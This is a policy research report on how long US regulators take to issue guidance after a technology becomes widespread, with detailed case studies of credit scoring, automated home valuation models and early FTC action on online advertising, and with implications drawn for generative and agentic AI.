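# How long regulators take to issue guidance after a technology becomes widespread, and what this implies for generative and agentic AI

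## How the time between adoption and guidance is measured

According to *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit* (Poon, 2007), Fair, Isaac & Company had installed the first commercially produced credit scorecards by 1958. These were printed cards that turned a loan applicant's answers into a number. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, issued its bulletin advising them on such models 39 years later (OCC, 1997).

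Most federal agencies in the United States supervise a field of activity rather than a technology. When lenders, landlords, doctors or shops adopt a new tool, the laws of their field already cover much of what they do with it. The agency in charge (the sector regulator) often publishes guidance on the tool only after it has become ordinary. Guidance is a published statement of how existing law applies, or of what the agency's examiners will look for, and it does not bind the public as a regulation does. Firms may hesitate in the meantime. In May 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that some financial firms adopt AI cautiously because they are unsure how the rules might apply to it. The question of how existing law applies has become more important since November 2022, when ChatGPT brought generative AI (systems that produce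 text, images, audio or code on request) into mass use. It also arises with AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and take actions such as sending payments with limited human direction.

### The agencies and their instruments

Nine federal agencies matter most for lending, housing, medicine and online commerce.

| Agency | Field | Guidance and staff instructions | Binding rules | Enforcement |
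| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HUD (Department of Housing and Urban Development) | Housing programs; housing discrimination | Guidance memos; instructions to investigators | Fair housing regulations | Discrimination charges |
| OCC | National banks; federal savings associations | Bulletins; examiner handbooks | Bank regulations | Examination findings; orders; fines |
| Federal Reserve | Bank holding companies; state banks that belong to the Federal Reserve System | Supervision letters; examiner manuals | Bank regulations | Examination findings; orders; fines |
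| FDIC (Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation) | State banks outside the Federal Reserve System | Letters to banks; examiner manuals | Bank regulations | Examination findings; orders; fines |
| CFPB (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau) | Consumer finance, including banks with over $10 billion in assets | Circulars; examination manual | Consumer finance regulations | Lawsuits; orders |
| FTC (Federal Trade Commission) | Unfair or deceptive practices; competition | Guides and policy statements; no examiners | Trade regulation rules | Injunctions; restitution; some civil penalties |
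| FDA (Food and Drug Administration) | Drugs and medical devices | Guidance documents; inspector instructions | Product regulations | Warning letters; seizures |
| DEA (Drug Enforcement Administration) | Controlled drugs, including their prescription | Guidance letters | Registration and prescribing rules | Loss of registration; penalties |
| CMS (Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services) | Medicare and Medicaid | Manuals; instructions to contractors | Payment and participation rules | Recovery of payments; loss of billing rights |

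Because of the boundaries between these fields, one technology can have several guidance dates, depending on which firms' customers are considered. A bank's charter usually decides who regulates it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services* (2025), so two firms can do much the same thing under different supervisors. A small example is the OCC's bulletin on credit scoring, which applied to national banks from 1997 and which the OCC extended to federal savings associations as of November 2015.

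Guidance and binding rules also take different amounts of time because they follow different procedures. To make a binding rule, an agency generally has to publish a proposal, take public comments, and publish the final text at least 30 days before it takes effect, after which anyone with standing can challenge it in court. The law exempts guidance from the comment period and the 30-day wait. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021), agencies can therefore issue and revoke guidance faster and with fewer staff. The ease of revoking it matters as much as the ease of issuing it. In 2019 President Trump ordered agencies to review their guidance and rescind any that should no longer be in effect, and in January 2021 President Biden revoked that order.

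Regulators and their critics disagree about how much force guidance has. The Federal Reserve's final rule, *Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021), confirms that guidance creates no enforceable obligation and that the Fed does not criticize banks for a "violation" of it. The FDA describes its guidance documents as its "current thinking" and lets companies take another approach if that approach satisfies the law. Critics reply that agencies treat their own guidance as binding anyway, and some commentators think firms feel pressure to follow it even when the agency intends none. If firms change their conduct when guidance appears, its date is a meaningful endpoint for measuring the delay, whatever its legal status.

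### Where the clock starts and where it stops

Credit scoring has at least three defensible start dates. David Durand published a statistical study of credit applicants in 1941. Some retailers and mail-order houses reportedly began scoring their own applicants during the 1940s. Fair, Isaac's commercial scorecards followed by 1958. The OCC wrote in 1997 that lenders had had scoring models for more than 50 years, which would make the delay longer than the 39 years counted from 1958.

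None of those dates shows when scoring became common, which is the date a bank supervisor would probably care about. Fair, Isaac wrote to fifty of the country's largest consumer lenders and, Poon reports, one replied. It was a finance company, not a national bank, so the OCC had no authority over the product's first buyer. Measuring the regulator's delay from invention or first sale therefore includes years when it had little or nothing to regulate.

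The end point is just as loosely defined. An agency head may give a speech about a technology, staff may publish guidance, lawyers may bring a case, or the agency may finish a binding rule, and years can separate these events. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Closing the “RegLag” Between Prospective Regulated Activity and Regulation*, John Bagby and Nizan Packin, who study financial regulation, define "RegLag" as the time from the start of an activity to the moment a response is "announced or adopted". Announcement and adoption can be far apart, and a rule's duties can start long after its adoption. The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024, but after amendments in 2026 some of its duties for high-risk systems start only in December 2027 and others in August 2028. Bagby and Packin's definition also covers only activities that are eventually regulated, which biases any average downward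 because it leaves out technologies that regulators never address.

Even guidance can be hard to date. The OCC had already mentioned scoring models in a handbook on credit card lending that it sent to every bank in October 1996, seven months before its 1997 bulletin. That gap is negligible in a 39-year delay but would be large for a technology that spreads in two years.

### Five dates and the guidance lag

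The same five dates, where they exist, make one case comparable with another:

- First commercial use: the first sale or paid use in the sector.
- Mass adoption: the first dated survey or count in which about a quarter of the relevant people or firms use the technology. Where no such figure exists, the nearest dated one stands in for it, with a note to that effect.
- First guidance: the first published guidance from the sector regulator that addresses the technology by name.
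- First binding rule: the first regulation with the force of law that does the same, dated by its final publication rather than by its effective date.
- Withdrawal: the day, if any, on which the agency rescinds or replaces the guidance.

The guidance lag is the time from mass adoption to first guidance. It is negative when the agency issued guidance before mass adoption. Time in force is how long the guidance stayed in effect. An oversight gap is a period of mass use when no guidance or rule on the technology was in effect.

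The measured gap between adoption and guidance depends heavily on which dates are used. Suppose a company sells lenders a tool that rates how trustworthy an applicant's voice sounds. The first lender buys it in 1995. In 2006 the head of the lenders' regulator gives a speech about it, and in 2008 a survey finds that 26% of lenders use it. The regulator publishes guidance in 2011, brings its first case in 2014, withdraws the guidance in 2017 and completes a binding rule in 2020.

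| The clock stops at | Years from first sale (1995) | Years from mass adoption (2008) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speech (2006) | 11 | −2 |
| Guidance (2011) | 16 | 3 |
| Enforcement case (2014) | 19 | 6 |
| Binding rule (2020) | 25 | 12 |

The agency's delay can be accurately measured as 3, 12 or 25 years, depending on the start and end points. The 12-year figure counts only binding rules and starts from the point of common use. The guidance lag is 3 years, but this understates how long lenders went without guidance, because the withdrawal left them with none from 2017 to 2020. Together, the two gaps cover six of the first twelve years of mass use.

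Surveys may miss the date when a quarter of firms had adopted a tool. If the first survey finds that 60% already use it, that date was earlier and the measured lag is too short. The lag also depends on which population is counted, since a quarter of lenders may make well over half of all loans. Where an agency has not issued guidance, the lag can only be given as a minimum, such as "at least four years". Leaving these cases out would make regulators look faster than they are.

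### Earlier attempts to put numbers on the delay

Few people have tried to measure, case by case, how long regulators take to respond to new technology. One attempt, a set of informal notes from June 2013, distinguishes regulatory delay from regulatory lag. Regulatory delay is the time a usable technology spends waiting for permission. Regulatory lag is the time between a technology becoming feasible and the authorities reacting to it. A new medical device that needs FDA clearance can face delay. Most software needs no one's permission, so it is mainly subject to lag.

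The lag for computer hacking lasted decades. Hobbyists were tricking the telephone network into giving free calls by the mid-1960s, but Congress didn't pass the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act until the mid-1980s, and prosecutions stayed sporadic and light after that. The lag for high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares in fractions of a second, is harder to measure because the practice became possible around 1998 but stayed marginal until about 2005. On 6 May 2010 share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, in what traders called the flash crash. On 10 June the Securities and Exchange Commission published rules that paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% or more within five minutes.

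The commission therefore took twelve years, five years or five weeks to respond, depending on the starting point. Arguably it had not responded at all, because the pauses applied to every trader, fast or slow, and the notes predicted that serious regulation of high-speed trading itself was still years away. The notes concluded that governments respond on the scale of political cycles, and that AI could develop for five years or more without meaningful political control.

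These estimates are probably useful only for their order of magnitude. The starting points vary between discovery, feasibility and growth. The end points are mostly statutes and rules, so the notes don't measure the time to an agency's own guidance, which usually comes first. They include some usage figures, such as the data firm Tabb Group's estimate that high-speed firms' share of American stock trading fell from 61% to 51% in the three years to October 2012, but don't use them to set a starting date. The cases are also famous ones, and people tend to remember the slow responses.

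*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026), by contrast, defines its lags carefully but measures none of them. It covers embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that combine AI with sensing and motion, and divides the governance lag into three parts. Observational lag is the time before officials can reliably see where a technology is in use and what it changes. Institutional lag is the time from a verified signal to a substantive response. Distributive lag is the time before help reaches the workers or regions that lose out. Liu's example is a warehouse where robots take over moving goods while people still pick and pack. No job disappears, so employment statistics don't reflect the change, and an agency that relies on them has no signal to respond to.

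Under Liu's definition, the lag ends only when a response changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, activates a funded adjustment scheme or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations alone do not count. Read literally, this test would exclude most guidance, since guidance changes no one's obligations. That seems too strict for bank supervision. The 1997 bulletin also instructed OCC examiners to find out whether each bank used scoring models, review its controls and follow up where those controls needed improvement, which would have affected banks more directly than a speech.

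Liu's scheme shows two things that the guidance lag misses. Measuring from a survey leaves out the observational lag, the time before anyone had measured adoption, and stopping at publication does not show whether anything then changed for the people affected. But Liu does not measure these intervals. General-model robots are still mostly in research, pilots or early commercial use, and the one worked example of a trigger, a 20% rise in robots' operating hours within a year alongside a 10% fall in workers' hours on the same tasks, is an illustration not based on data. Applying the scheme to past cases would require records of task-level deployment, which hardly anyone kept.

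### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Scholars use the term "pacing problem" for technology changing faster than legal institutions can adapt. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to work by the law professor Gary Marchant and others, and pairs it with an older idea, the Collingridge dilemma, from David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. A government can steer a technology easily while it is new, but does not yet know what effects it will have. By the time the effects are clear, firms and customers have built around the technology and changing course is expensive. If pacing were the only problem, a shorter lag would always be better, but the Collingridge dilemma implies that a very short lag may mean the agency based its guidance on guesswork and will have to withdraw it. This is a reason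 to record how long guidance stays in force alongside the lag. Mistakes in guidance are at least easier to correct than mistakes in rules, because an agency can revise guidance without repeating a full rulemaking.

Lyria Bennett Moses, a legal scholar, objects in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) that the picture of a race between law and technology treats both as having a measurable stage of progress. She prefers to ask what kind of legal problem a technology has created, and finds four: society may need a special law for the new conduct, people may be unsure how existing rules apply to it, existing rules may cover too much or too little, or a rule may rest on a premise that no longer holds. Guidance can reduce uncertainty but can do little about an obsolete statute, so a short guidance lag is weak evidence that the law has adapted if the problem lay in the statute. Some inventions also create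 no legal problem (Bennett Moses's example is the electric can opener), so an agency that publishes nothing about them is not late.

### General law applies during the lag

Regulators can still enforce existing law during an oversight gap. Officials at the federal financial regulators told GAO that existing laws generally apply to financial services whether or not a firm uses AI, so lending law covers a loan officer who uses a model as well as one who uses pencil and paper. The Federal Reserve states that it does not need to issue guidance before using its legal powers. The CFPB has taken six enforcement actions related to AI since 2020, including one in 2022 against a large bank whose automated fraud detection system had unlawfully frozen customers' accounts. Since fiscal year 2020 the OCC has issued 17 "matters requiring attention" about AI, which are findings that examiners deliver to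 a bank and expect it to fix. Banks generally receive these in confidence, so a measure built on published documents misses them.

General guidance can also fill part of the gap. The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC have long-standing guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank relies on a faulty model, and its principles apply to AI models but are not specific to them. Counting only guidance that addresses a technology by name therefore overstates the lag where general guidance is adequate. The argument for counting this way is that firms find the general guidance incomplete. Several industry representatives told GAO that regulators could clarify how their guidance applies to AI, including what a lender must be able to explain about a model's decision.

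The scope of general guidance also varies between supervisors. The National Credit Union Administration's model guidance, which dates from October 2016, covers only interest rate risk, although its officials say credit unions now also use models for loan underwriting and fraud detection.

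## Lending: credit scores and automated home valuations

Lenders were using statistical models to decide whom to lend to long before anyone called such models AI. A binding rule with a test for credit scoring systems took effect in March 1977, and the OCC published its first guidance devoted to scoring 20 years later, in May 1997. For automated home valuations, guidance came first, in 2010, and a binding rule followed in 2024.

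### How a scorecard works

A loan officer who judges applications by hand often checks them against a set of requirements, such as a maximum debt-to-income ratio, and may reject an applicant who fails one without looking at the rest. With a scorecard, strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. This account of the method follows the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007).

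Developers start with a sample of past borrowers, which by a traditional rule of thumb should include at least 1,500 who defaulted. The developers split each characteristic into ranges and use a logistic regression to set the points for each range. The regression estimates the logarithm of the odds that a borrower repays, so points add up, and a fixed number of extra points multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. The developers then check the card against borrowers they left out of the sample. A typical card has eight to fifteen characteristics, but the invented one below has four.

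| Characteristic | Worst range | Middle range | Best range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late payments in the past two years | Two or more: 5 | One: 25 | None: 45 |
| Share of credit limits in use | Over 90%: 5 | 50–90%: 20 | Under 50%: 40 |
| Time in current job | Under 1 year: 10 | 1–4 years: 20 | 5 years or more: 35 |
| Bankruptcy or court judgment | Yes: 0 | | No: 30 |

Suppose the lender earns $100 on each repaid loan and loses $1,000 on each default. It breaks even when ten customers repay for every one who defaults. If applicants with 100 points have repaid at odds of 10 to 1, and the odds double with every 20 additional points, then the odds at score *s* are 10 × 2^((*s* − 100)/20) to 1. The lender should therefore set its cut-off at 100.

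Maria has held her job for seven years (35 points), uses 30% of her credit limits (40) and has no court record (30), but has paid late twice (5). Her 110 points imply odds of repayment of about 14 to 1, and loans to people like her earn an average of about $27. A loan officer who refused anyone with two late payments would have turned her down. David has never paid late (45) and has no court record (30), but he started his job eight months ago (10) and uses 95% of his limits (5). His 90 points imply odds of about 7 to 1 and an average loss of about $36, so the card rejects him. A loan officer who lends to him anyway, perhaps because she knows he moved to a better-paid job, is making an override.

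Overrides can be sensible when the loan officer knows something relevant that isn't on the scorecard, but they can also be expensive. In *Scoring puts up higher numbers*, a mid-1990s article in American Banker, a senior vice president at Liberty National Bank in Louisville attributed about 40% of the bank's bad loans to the 7% of applicants who scored below its cut-off. If 7% was also their share of borrowers, they defaulted about nine times as often as everyone else. The bank didn't ban such loans outright, and would make one if a car dealer with whom it had a strong relationship asked on behalf of a next-door neighbor.

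### How scoring spread

Credit scoring spread slowly after Fair, Isaac introduced its first commercial scorecards, starting with large retailers and finance companies. According to the Federal Reserve Board, most of the country's largest commercial banks, finance companies and credit card issuers used scoring by the end of the 1970s. The Board gives no percentage and cites no survey, so this report uses the end of the 1970s as an approximate date for mass adoption. Adoption probably reached 25 percent some years earlier.

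Credit scoring suited credit cards because issuers make very many small loans, each with a small expected return, and cannot afford a loan officer's time on every one. For two decades lenders mostly built scorecards from their own customers' records, since credit bureau files were limited in scope and relatively expensive. Once national bureaus emerged, developers could sell a general-purpose score based only on a person's credit file. Management Decision Systems introduced one in 1987, and Fair, Isaac also had one. By the end of the 1980s such scores were an established type of product. In the mid-1990s a custom scorecard cost about $20,000, while a large user could buy a bureau's score for as little as ten cents.

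Credit scoring spread to new kinds of lending in the 1990s. In the middle of the decade, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy home loans from lenders, recommended general-purpose scores for the mortgages they bought. Small-business loans had seemed too varied to score until analysts found that the owner's personal credit history predicted repayment well, especially for loans under $100,000. *The Diffusion of Financial Innovations* (Akhavein, Frame and White, 2001) used a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of the 200 largest American banking organizations. Of the 95 it could analyze, 55 or 56 (the paper gives both figures) scored small-business loans by June 1997, and only nine had done so before 1995. Larger organizations and those in the New York district adopted scoring earlier. About half of the 200 did not answer the survey, and if banks without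 scoring were less likely to reply, the true share was lower.

Credit scoring has at least two adoption dates. Large lenders had adopted it for consumer credit by the end of the 1970s, but adoption for small-business loans didn't reach a quarter until sometime between the start of 1995 and the middle of 1997.

### Why the rule came early

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. Amendments enacted on 23 March 1976 added other grounds, including race, color, religion, national origin, age and receipt of public assistance, and took effect on 23 March 1977.

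Age was harder to deal with than the other characteristics because older people repay more reliably on average, so a scorecard that ignores age predicts less well. Congress compromised by letting lenders consider age in a properly developed, empirically derived credit system. The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote Regulation B to implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had to define what counted as such a system.

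The Board published its draft in July 1976, less than four months after the amendments became law. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Proposed Revision of Regulation B* (1976), a qualifying system had to predict an applicant's likely willingness and ability to repay from a numerical score, with points that came from the lender's past experience with applicants. To count as statistically sound it had to meet three conditions:

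- Its developers used generally accepted sampling procedures.
- It had a statistically significant relation to credit risk.
- Its purpose was to predict creditworthiness in the lender's legitimate business interests, such as keeping bad debts and operating costs down.

Even a sound scoring system could not penalize applicants for old age. If a scorecard gave the most points for age to people between 55 and 60, a 65-year-old had to receive at least as many.

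The revised Regulation B took effect on 23 March 1977. The Federal Reserve Board had moved quickly because the protections would start that day, and lenders needed to know by then what they could do. Concern about credit scoring, which entered the law as an exception to a ban on discrimination, had little to do with the speed. The rule let lenders use a sound scorecard, and the Board did not have to decide whether any particular bank's scorecard worked well or whether its staff used it properly.

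Regulation B had two other provisions that still matter for lending models. One gave rejected applicants a right to specific reasons for the rejection. The other, in a footnote, was the "effects test", which the Board borrowed from employment law and lawyers now call disparate impact. Under this test, a lender could break the law without intending to discriminate if a criterion shut out a protected group and the lender could not show that it was related to creditworthiness. Even a related criterion could fail if a less discriminatory one would serve the lender as well.

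Applicants found the effects test hard to use in the early cases described in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (Rohner, 1979). In *Carroll v. Exxon*, an unmarried woman argued that Exxon's scoring system discriminated against single people because it asked about dependents, and the court held that she had not made an initial case. In another lawsuit, the plaintiff argued that a card issuer's length-of-employment criterion disadvantaged women, then dropped the claim when an analysis of the issuer's applications showed no statistically significant bias. The court in *Carroll* did find Exxon's explanation to Ms. Carroll inadequate, since Exxon had told her only that a credit bureau could supply little or no definitive information about her.

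The rule also left open how parts of it applied to scorecards. Two years after the Federal Reserve Board issued this binding rule, its press release *Regulation B amended to clarify definition of creditor* (19 April 1979) included a request for public comment on how the anti-discrimination rules should apply to certain scoring systems.

### Why the guidance came late

The OCC's bulletin of 20 May 1997 came 18 years after that request. It dealt with fair lending too, but most of it concerned something Regulation B barely touched: whether banks used their models competently. The OCC wrote that over the previous several months its examiners had found banks misusing scoring models. They had seen five kinds of fault:

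- Staff lacked the training to monitor how well a model performed.
- Information systems were too poor to track or validate the model.
- Banks applied models to products, groups of applicants or regions for which the developers had not designed them, without checking that they still worked.
- Banks used models inconsistently, with too many overrides.
- Some models included characteristics that might discriminate or have a disparate impact.

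The OCC also wanted banks to compare a model's predictions with actual results and to act when its performance got worse, for example by moving the cut-off or commissioning a new scorecard. The OCC (1997) added in a news release that banks needed controls before, during and after scoring, because staff could treat people unequally without changing the model. If an employee helped Maria tidy up her application before scoring it but didn't help David, the bank could be breaking fair lending law even though the scorecard was neutral.

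In American Banker's *OCC Bulletin Cautions Bankers About Applying Credit Scoring Models*, Wayne Rushton, a senior OCC official, said too many overrides meant that a bank might not be applying its lending criteria uniformly. He accepted that a bank trying to expand one kind of lending might override more often, as long as it did so fairly. Kevin Blakely, the head of risk management at KeyCorp, thought the warning was justified and linked it to recent losses on consumer loans.

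The most plausible reason the OCC issued guidance in 1997 and not 1980 is that scoring had just spread to people who were new to it. Card issuers had specialist staff and long experience. In the mid-1990s, banks began using scoring for mortgages and small-business loans, with little data on how the models would perform there. Using a model outside its intended population is one of the faults on the OCC's list. No statute required the OCC to write about scoring, so guidance had to wait until examiners saw trouble. There is little published evidence on this, though, and examiners could have been raising scoring problems with individual banks in confidence for years.

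The delay in guidance depends on the kind of loan. For consumer credit it is about 17 years, counting from the end of the 1970s, when most large lenders already used credit scoring. For small-business loans it is between zero and about two and a half years.

### What happened to the guidance

It was still hard to study whether scoring harmed minorities, because lenders are generally barred from recording an applicant's race except for mortgages. This is an extreme case of what Liu calls observational lag. Congress ordered a study in 2003, and the Federal Reserve Board delivered it in August 2007. Its staff matched the credit records of 301,536 anonymous people with Social Security data on race, sex and age, then compared their June 2003 scores with how their loans performed over the next 18 months.

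On a scale where the median person scores 50, the average credit score was 54.8 for Asian people, 54.0 for non-Hispanic white people, 38.2 for Hispanic people and 25.6 for Black people. Adjusting for age, sex, marital status, estimated income and neighborhood removed more than half of the gap between Black and white people and about three-quarters of the gap between Hispanic and white people. Scores predicted repayment within every group. Black borrowers defaulted somewhat more often than their scores implied, whereas they would be expected to default less often if the scores understated their creditworthiness. Federal Reserve staff also built their own scoring model to test whether any characteristic worked mainly as a stand-in for race or another personal trait. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Fed Finds No Race Bias in Credit Scoring* (2007), the Board found "no compelling evidence"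 that scoring discriminated against minorities.

This was good evidence on general-purpose scores, and much better than anything regulators had before. It was weaker on individual lenders' practices, because the data lacked wealth and employment history and the staff tested their own model instead of the proprietary scorecards banks used. It also came 30 years after Regulation B.

On 4 April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued guidance on model risk, covering how banks should test and validate any model, including scorecards. The FDIC adopted it only in June 2017, so for six years two banks with identical models could have different guidance depending on their charter. The 1997 bulletin, the only OCC bulletin devoted to scoring, stayed in force alongside the 2011 guidance.

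The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin of 17 April, rescinded both the 1997 bulletin, with its appendix, and the 2011 guidance. The OCC issued the replacement jointly with the Federal Reserve and the FDIC. The 1997 bulletin had lasted nearly 29 years. The OCC cited supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modeling as reasons for the overhaul, but identified nothing wrong with the 1997 text in particular.

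The 2026 replacement guidance almost certainly covers scorecards. It excludes simple arithmetic, which is all that adding up the points involves, but it covers methods that use statistical theory to turn data into estimates, and developers use such methods to set the points. It leaves out generative and agentic AI. It also puts less pressure on banks than the 1997 bulletin, which gave examiners checks to make at every national bank, whatever its size. The agencies expect the 2026 guidance to matter mainly to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and they state that a bank will face no supervisory criticism for departing from it. Smaller banks that buy scorecards from vendors and monitor them badly were a central concern in 1997, but the guidance now covers them only if their exposure to model risk is significant.

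### Explaining refusals by machine learning

With a scorecard, the reasons for a refusal are easy to find. David lost 35 points against the best possible answer on his use of credit and 25 on time in his job, so the lender can give him those two reasons. Some lenders now use machine learning, in which software finds patterns across many variables that may interact. These models have no table of points, so the lender has to estimate the reasons, and different methods of doing so can disagree.

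The right to specific reasons applies to these lenders too. The CFPB, which took over Regulation B from the Federal Reserve in 2011, published a circular on this in the *Federal Register* on 14 June 2022. Its main point, according to the law firm Krieg DeVault, was that a lender cannot excuse itself by saying its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand". A second circular, 2023-03, published in April 2024, covered the CFPB's sample refusal form, which descends from a 1977 form that let lenders tick a line such as "no credit file". Under this circular, lenders could not tick the nearest box if the model had rejected the applicant for a different reason.

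The CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with 65 other documents, in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), published on 12 May. It gave three reasons for the whole batch: it now wanted guidance only where necessary and where it would reduce compliance costs, it had less need of interpretations because it was cutting back enforcement, and it saw little harm to firms that had relied on the documents because guidance is generally not binding. The National Consumer Law Center's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) points out that the CFPB did not dispute the content of any of the documents. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) repeats the CFPB's statement that the withdrawal is not necessarily final.

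The 2022 circular was in force for two years and eleven months, compared with nearly 29 years for the OCC's bulletin. The legal duty behind it survives because the right to reasons is in the Act itself. But lenders lost the regulator's view on how the duty applies to models they cannot easily explain, one of the points on which industry representatives had asked GAO for more clarity. The guidance lag for machine-learning underwriting cannot be calculated without knowing how many lenders used it at a given date.

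### The end of the effects test

The CFPB proposed amendments to Regulation B on 13 November 2025 and issued the final rule on 22 April 2026, five days after the OCC rescinded its scoring bulletin. According to Financial Services Perspectives (2026), the rule states that the Act does not authorize liability for disparate impact, narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricts special credit programs for disadvantaged groups. The first change matters most for scoring. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

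Under the old text, a lender with a sound scorecard usually had a good defense against a disparate impact claim, since a predictive characteristic has an obvious business purpose. The Federal Reserve Board noted in 2007 that even a sound model could have avoidable effects, because another version might predict as well with less harm to a protected group, or because a variable might predict mainly by standing in for membership of that group. Both problems are probably most common in machine-learning models with hundreds of inputs, and a lender can run into them unintentionally. Deliberately using a stand-in for race is still illegal, but using one by accident no longer violates the regulation as amended.

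The legal dispute is over whether the Act ever supported the test. In 1976 the Federal Reserve Board based the test on the legislative history, which directed courts to take account of effects, rather than on the Act's wording. The CFPB now reads the Act as prohibiting only intentional discrimination. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued on 27 May 2026, arguing that the Act permits disparate impact claims and that the agency exceeded its authority. In a statement, the Alliance linked the change to a greater risk from lenders' algorithms. According to the law blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB because the Act lacks the wording that usually supports such claims.

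The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, so it has applied since 21 July 2026. Written arguments run until 12 January 2027, so lenders that designed their model testing around the old standard don't know whether it will come back. The rule doesn't affect the Fair Housing Act, a separate statute that also covers home loans.

A second final rule, issued on 1 May 2026, narrows the data on small-business loans that lenders must report to regulators, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. The dropped items include prices and the reasons for refusals, which researchers would have needed to examine small-business scoring as the Federal Reserve examined consumer scores.

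### Automated home valuations

A mortgage lender needs to know what the home is worth because the home secures the loan. An automated valuation model estimates the home's value by computer, typically from records of sales and property features, instead of through an appraiser's visit.

Bank supervisors issued guidance on automated valuation models comparatively quickly. On 10 December 2010 the OCC, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the National Credit Union Administration published appraisal guidelines with an appendix that asked banks and credit unions to have procedures for selecting, using and validating the models. Earlier that year Congress had ordered a binding rule in section 1473(q) of the Dodd-Frank Act, the reform law that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Six agencies proposed that rule in June 2023, issued it on 17 July 2024 and published it in the Federal Register on 7 August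 2024 as *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models*. It took effect on 1 October 2025, 15 years after Congress ordered it.

Mortgage lenders, and firms that package mortgages into securities, must now have policies and controls that

- ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates,
- protect against manipulation of data,
- seek to avoid conflicts of interest,
- include random sample testing and reviews, and
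- comply with nondiscrimination law.

Congress named the first four standards, and the agencies added the last using their authority to include other factors. Firms decide how to meet the standards based on their size and the risk of their transactions. The rule covers lending decisions and certain securitization decisions, but not the use of a model only to monitor existing loans. Some commenters wanted it to apply to the companies that build the models, arguing that lenders have no control over how vendors design them. The agencies replied that lenders could work with vendors, as they do on other requirements. Some commenters also expected firms to need further guidance on the nondiscrimination standard.

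Rulemaking procedure explains little of the delay. The agencies took nearly 13 years to propose a rule, then less than 14 months to publish the final version. They received about 50 comments and changed little. The delay was probably due in part to the need for six agencies to agree, and the 2010 guidelines made the rule less urgent for the four that had written them. By contrast, a single agency wrote Regulation B, and the new protections had a fixed start date.

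The guidelines, however, applied only to banks and credit unions, and the CFPB and the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which supervises Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, were not parties to them. Mortgage companies that were not banks could follow them voluntarily, but no regulator expected them to. For these lenders the oversight gap lasted until October 2025, if they were already using the models widely. That cannot be checked, because the agencies gave no usage figures. In 2024 they wrote only that the mortgage industry had begun to use the models "with increasing frequency".

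### Case dates

| | Credit scoring | Automated home valuations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First commercial use | By 1958 | Before December 2010; no exact date |
| Mass adoption | End of the 1970s for consumer credit (stand-in: most of the largest lenders); 1995–97 for small-business loans | No dated figure |
| First guidance | 20 May 1997; an OCC handbook had mentioned scoring in October 1996 | 10 December 2010 |
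| First binding rule | Regulation B, in force 23 March 1977 | Published 7 August 2024, in force 1 October 2025 |
| Withdrawal | 17 April 2026 | None as of August 2024 |
| Guidance lag | About 17 years for consumer credit; at most about two and a half years for small-business loans | Unknown |
| Time in force | Nearly 29 years | At least 13 years |
| Oversight gap | None on fair lending after March 1977; about 17 years on whether banks used models competently | None for banks and credit unions after December 2010; up to 15 more years for other mortgage lenders |

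## Consumer protection: online advertising

The FTC sued over an online ad before the web had banner ads. The first case listed in the FTC's *Commission Enforcement Actions Involving the Internet and Online Services* (2003) is *FTC v. Corzine*, filed on 12 September 1994. The defendant had advertised a $99 credit repair kit on America Online, an early subscription service, and told buyers they could legally create a new credit file. A court froze his assets, and the case settled on 21 November. The online magazine HotWired ran the first banner ads on 27 October, while the case was pending.

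### How online advertising spread

Web advertising grew from nothing to an $8 billion business in six years. The revenue figures below come from the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade association, and the household figures come from Census Bureau surveys for the Department of Commerce.

| Year | Online ad revenue | Households with internet access | FTC internet cases since 1994 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
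| 1996 | $267 million | No figure | First group of cases in March |
| 1997 | $907 million | 18.6% (October) | 26 |
| 1998 | $1.9 billion | 26.2% (December) | No figure |
| 1999 | $4.6 billion | No figure | 100 (September) |
| 2000 | $8.1 billion | 41.5% (August) | Over 100 (May) |

Mass adoption therefore dates from December 1998, when a survey first found that a quarter of households had internet access. Individual use reached that level slightly earlier, because some people went online only at work or school. The share of Americans using the internet rose from 22% in October 1997 to 33% in December 1998.

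### Why cases came before guidance

The FTC could act in 1994 because Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in any medium. An ad is deceptive if a statement or omission in it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their decision to buy. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Neither test mentions a medium, so the FTC needed to show only that the credit repair claim was misleading, without a specific rule for America Online. According to the Los Angeles Times' *FTC Files Cyberspace Ad Complaint* (1994), the FTC's chairman, Janet Steiger, said online advertising would be "held to the same standards as advertising in other media".

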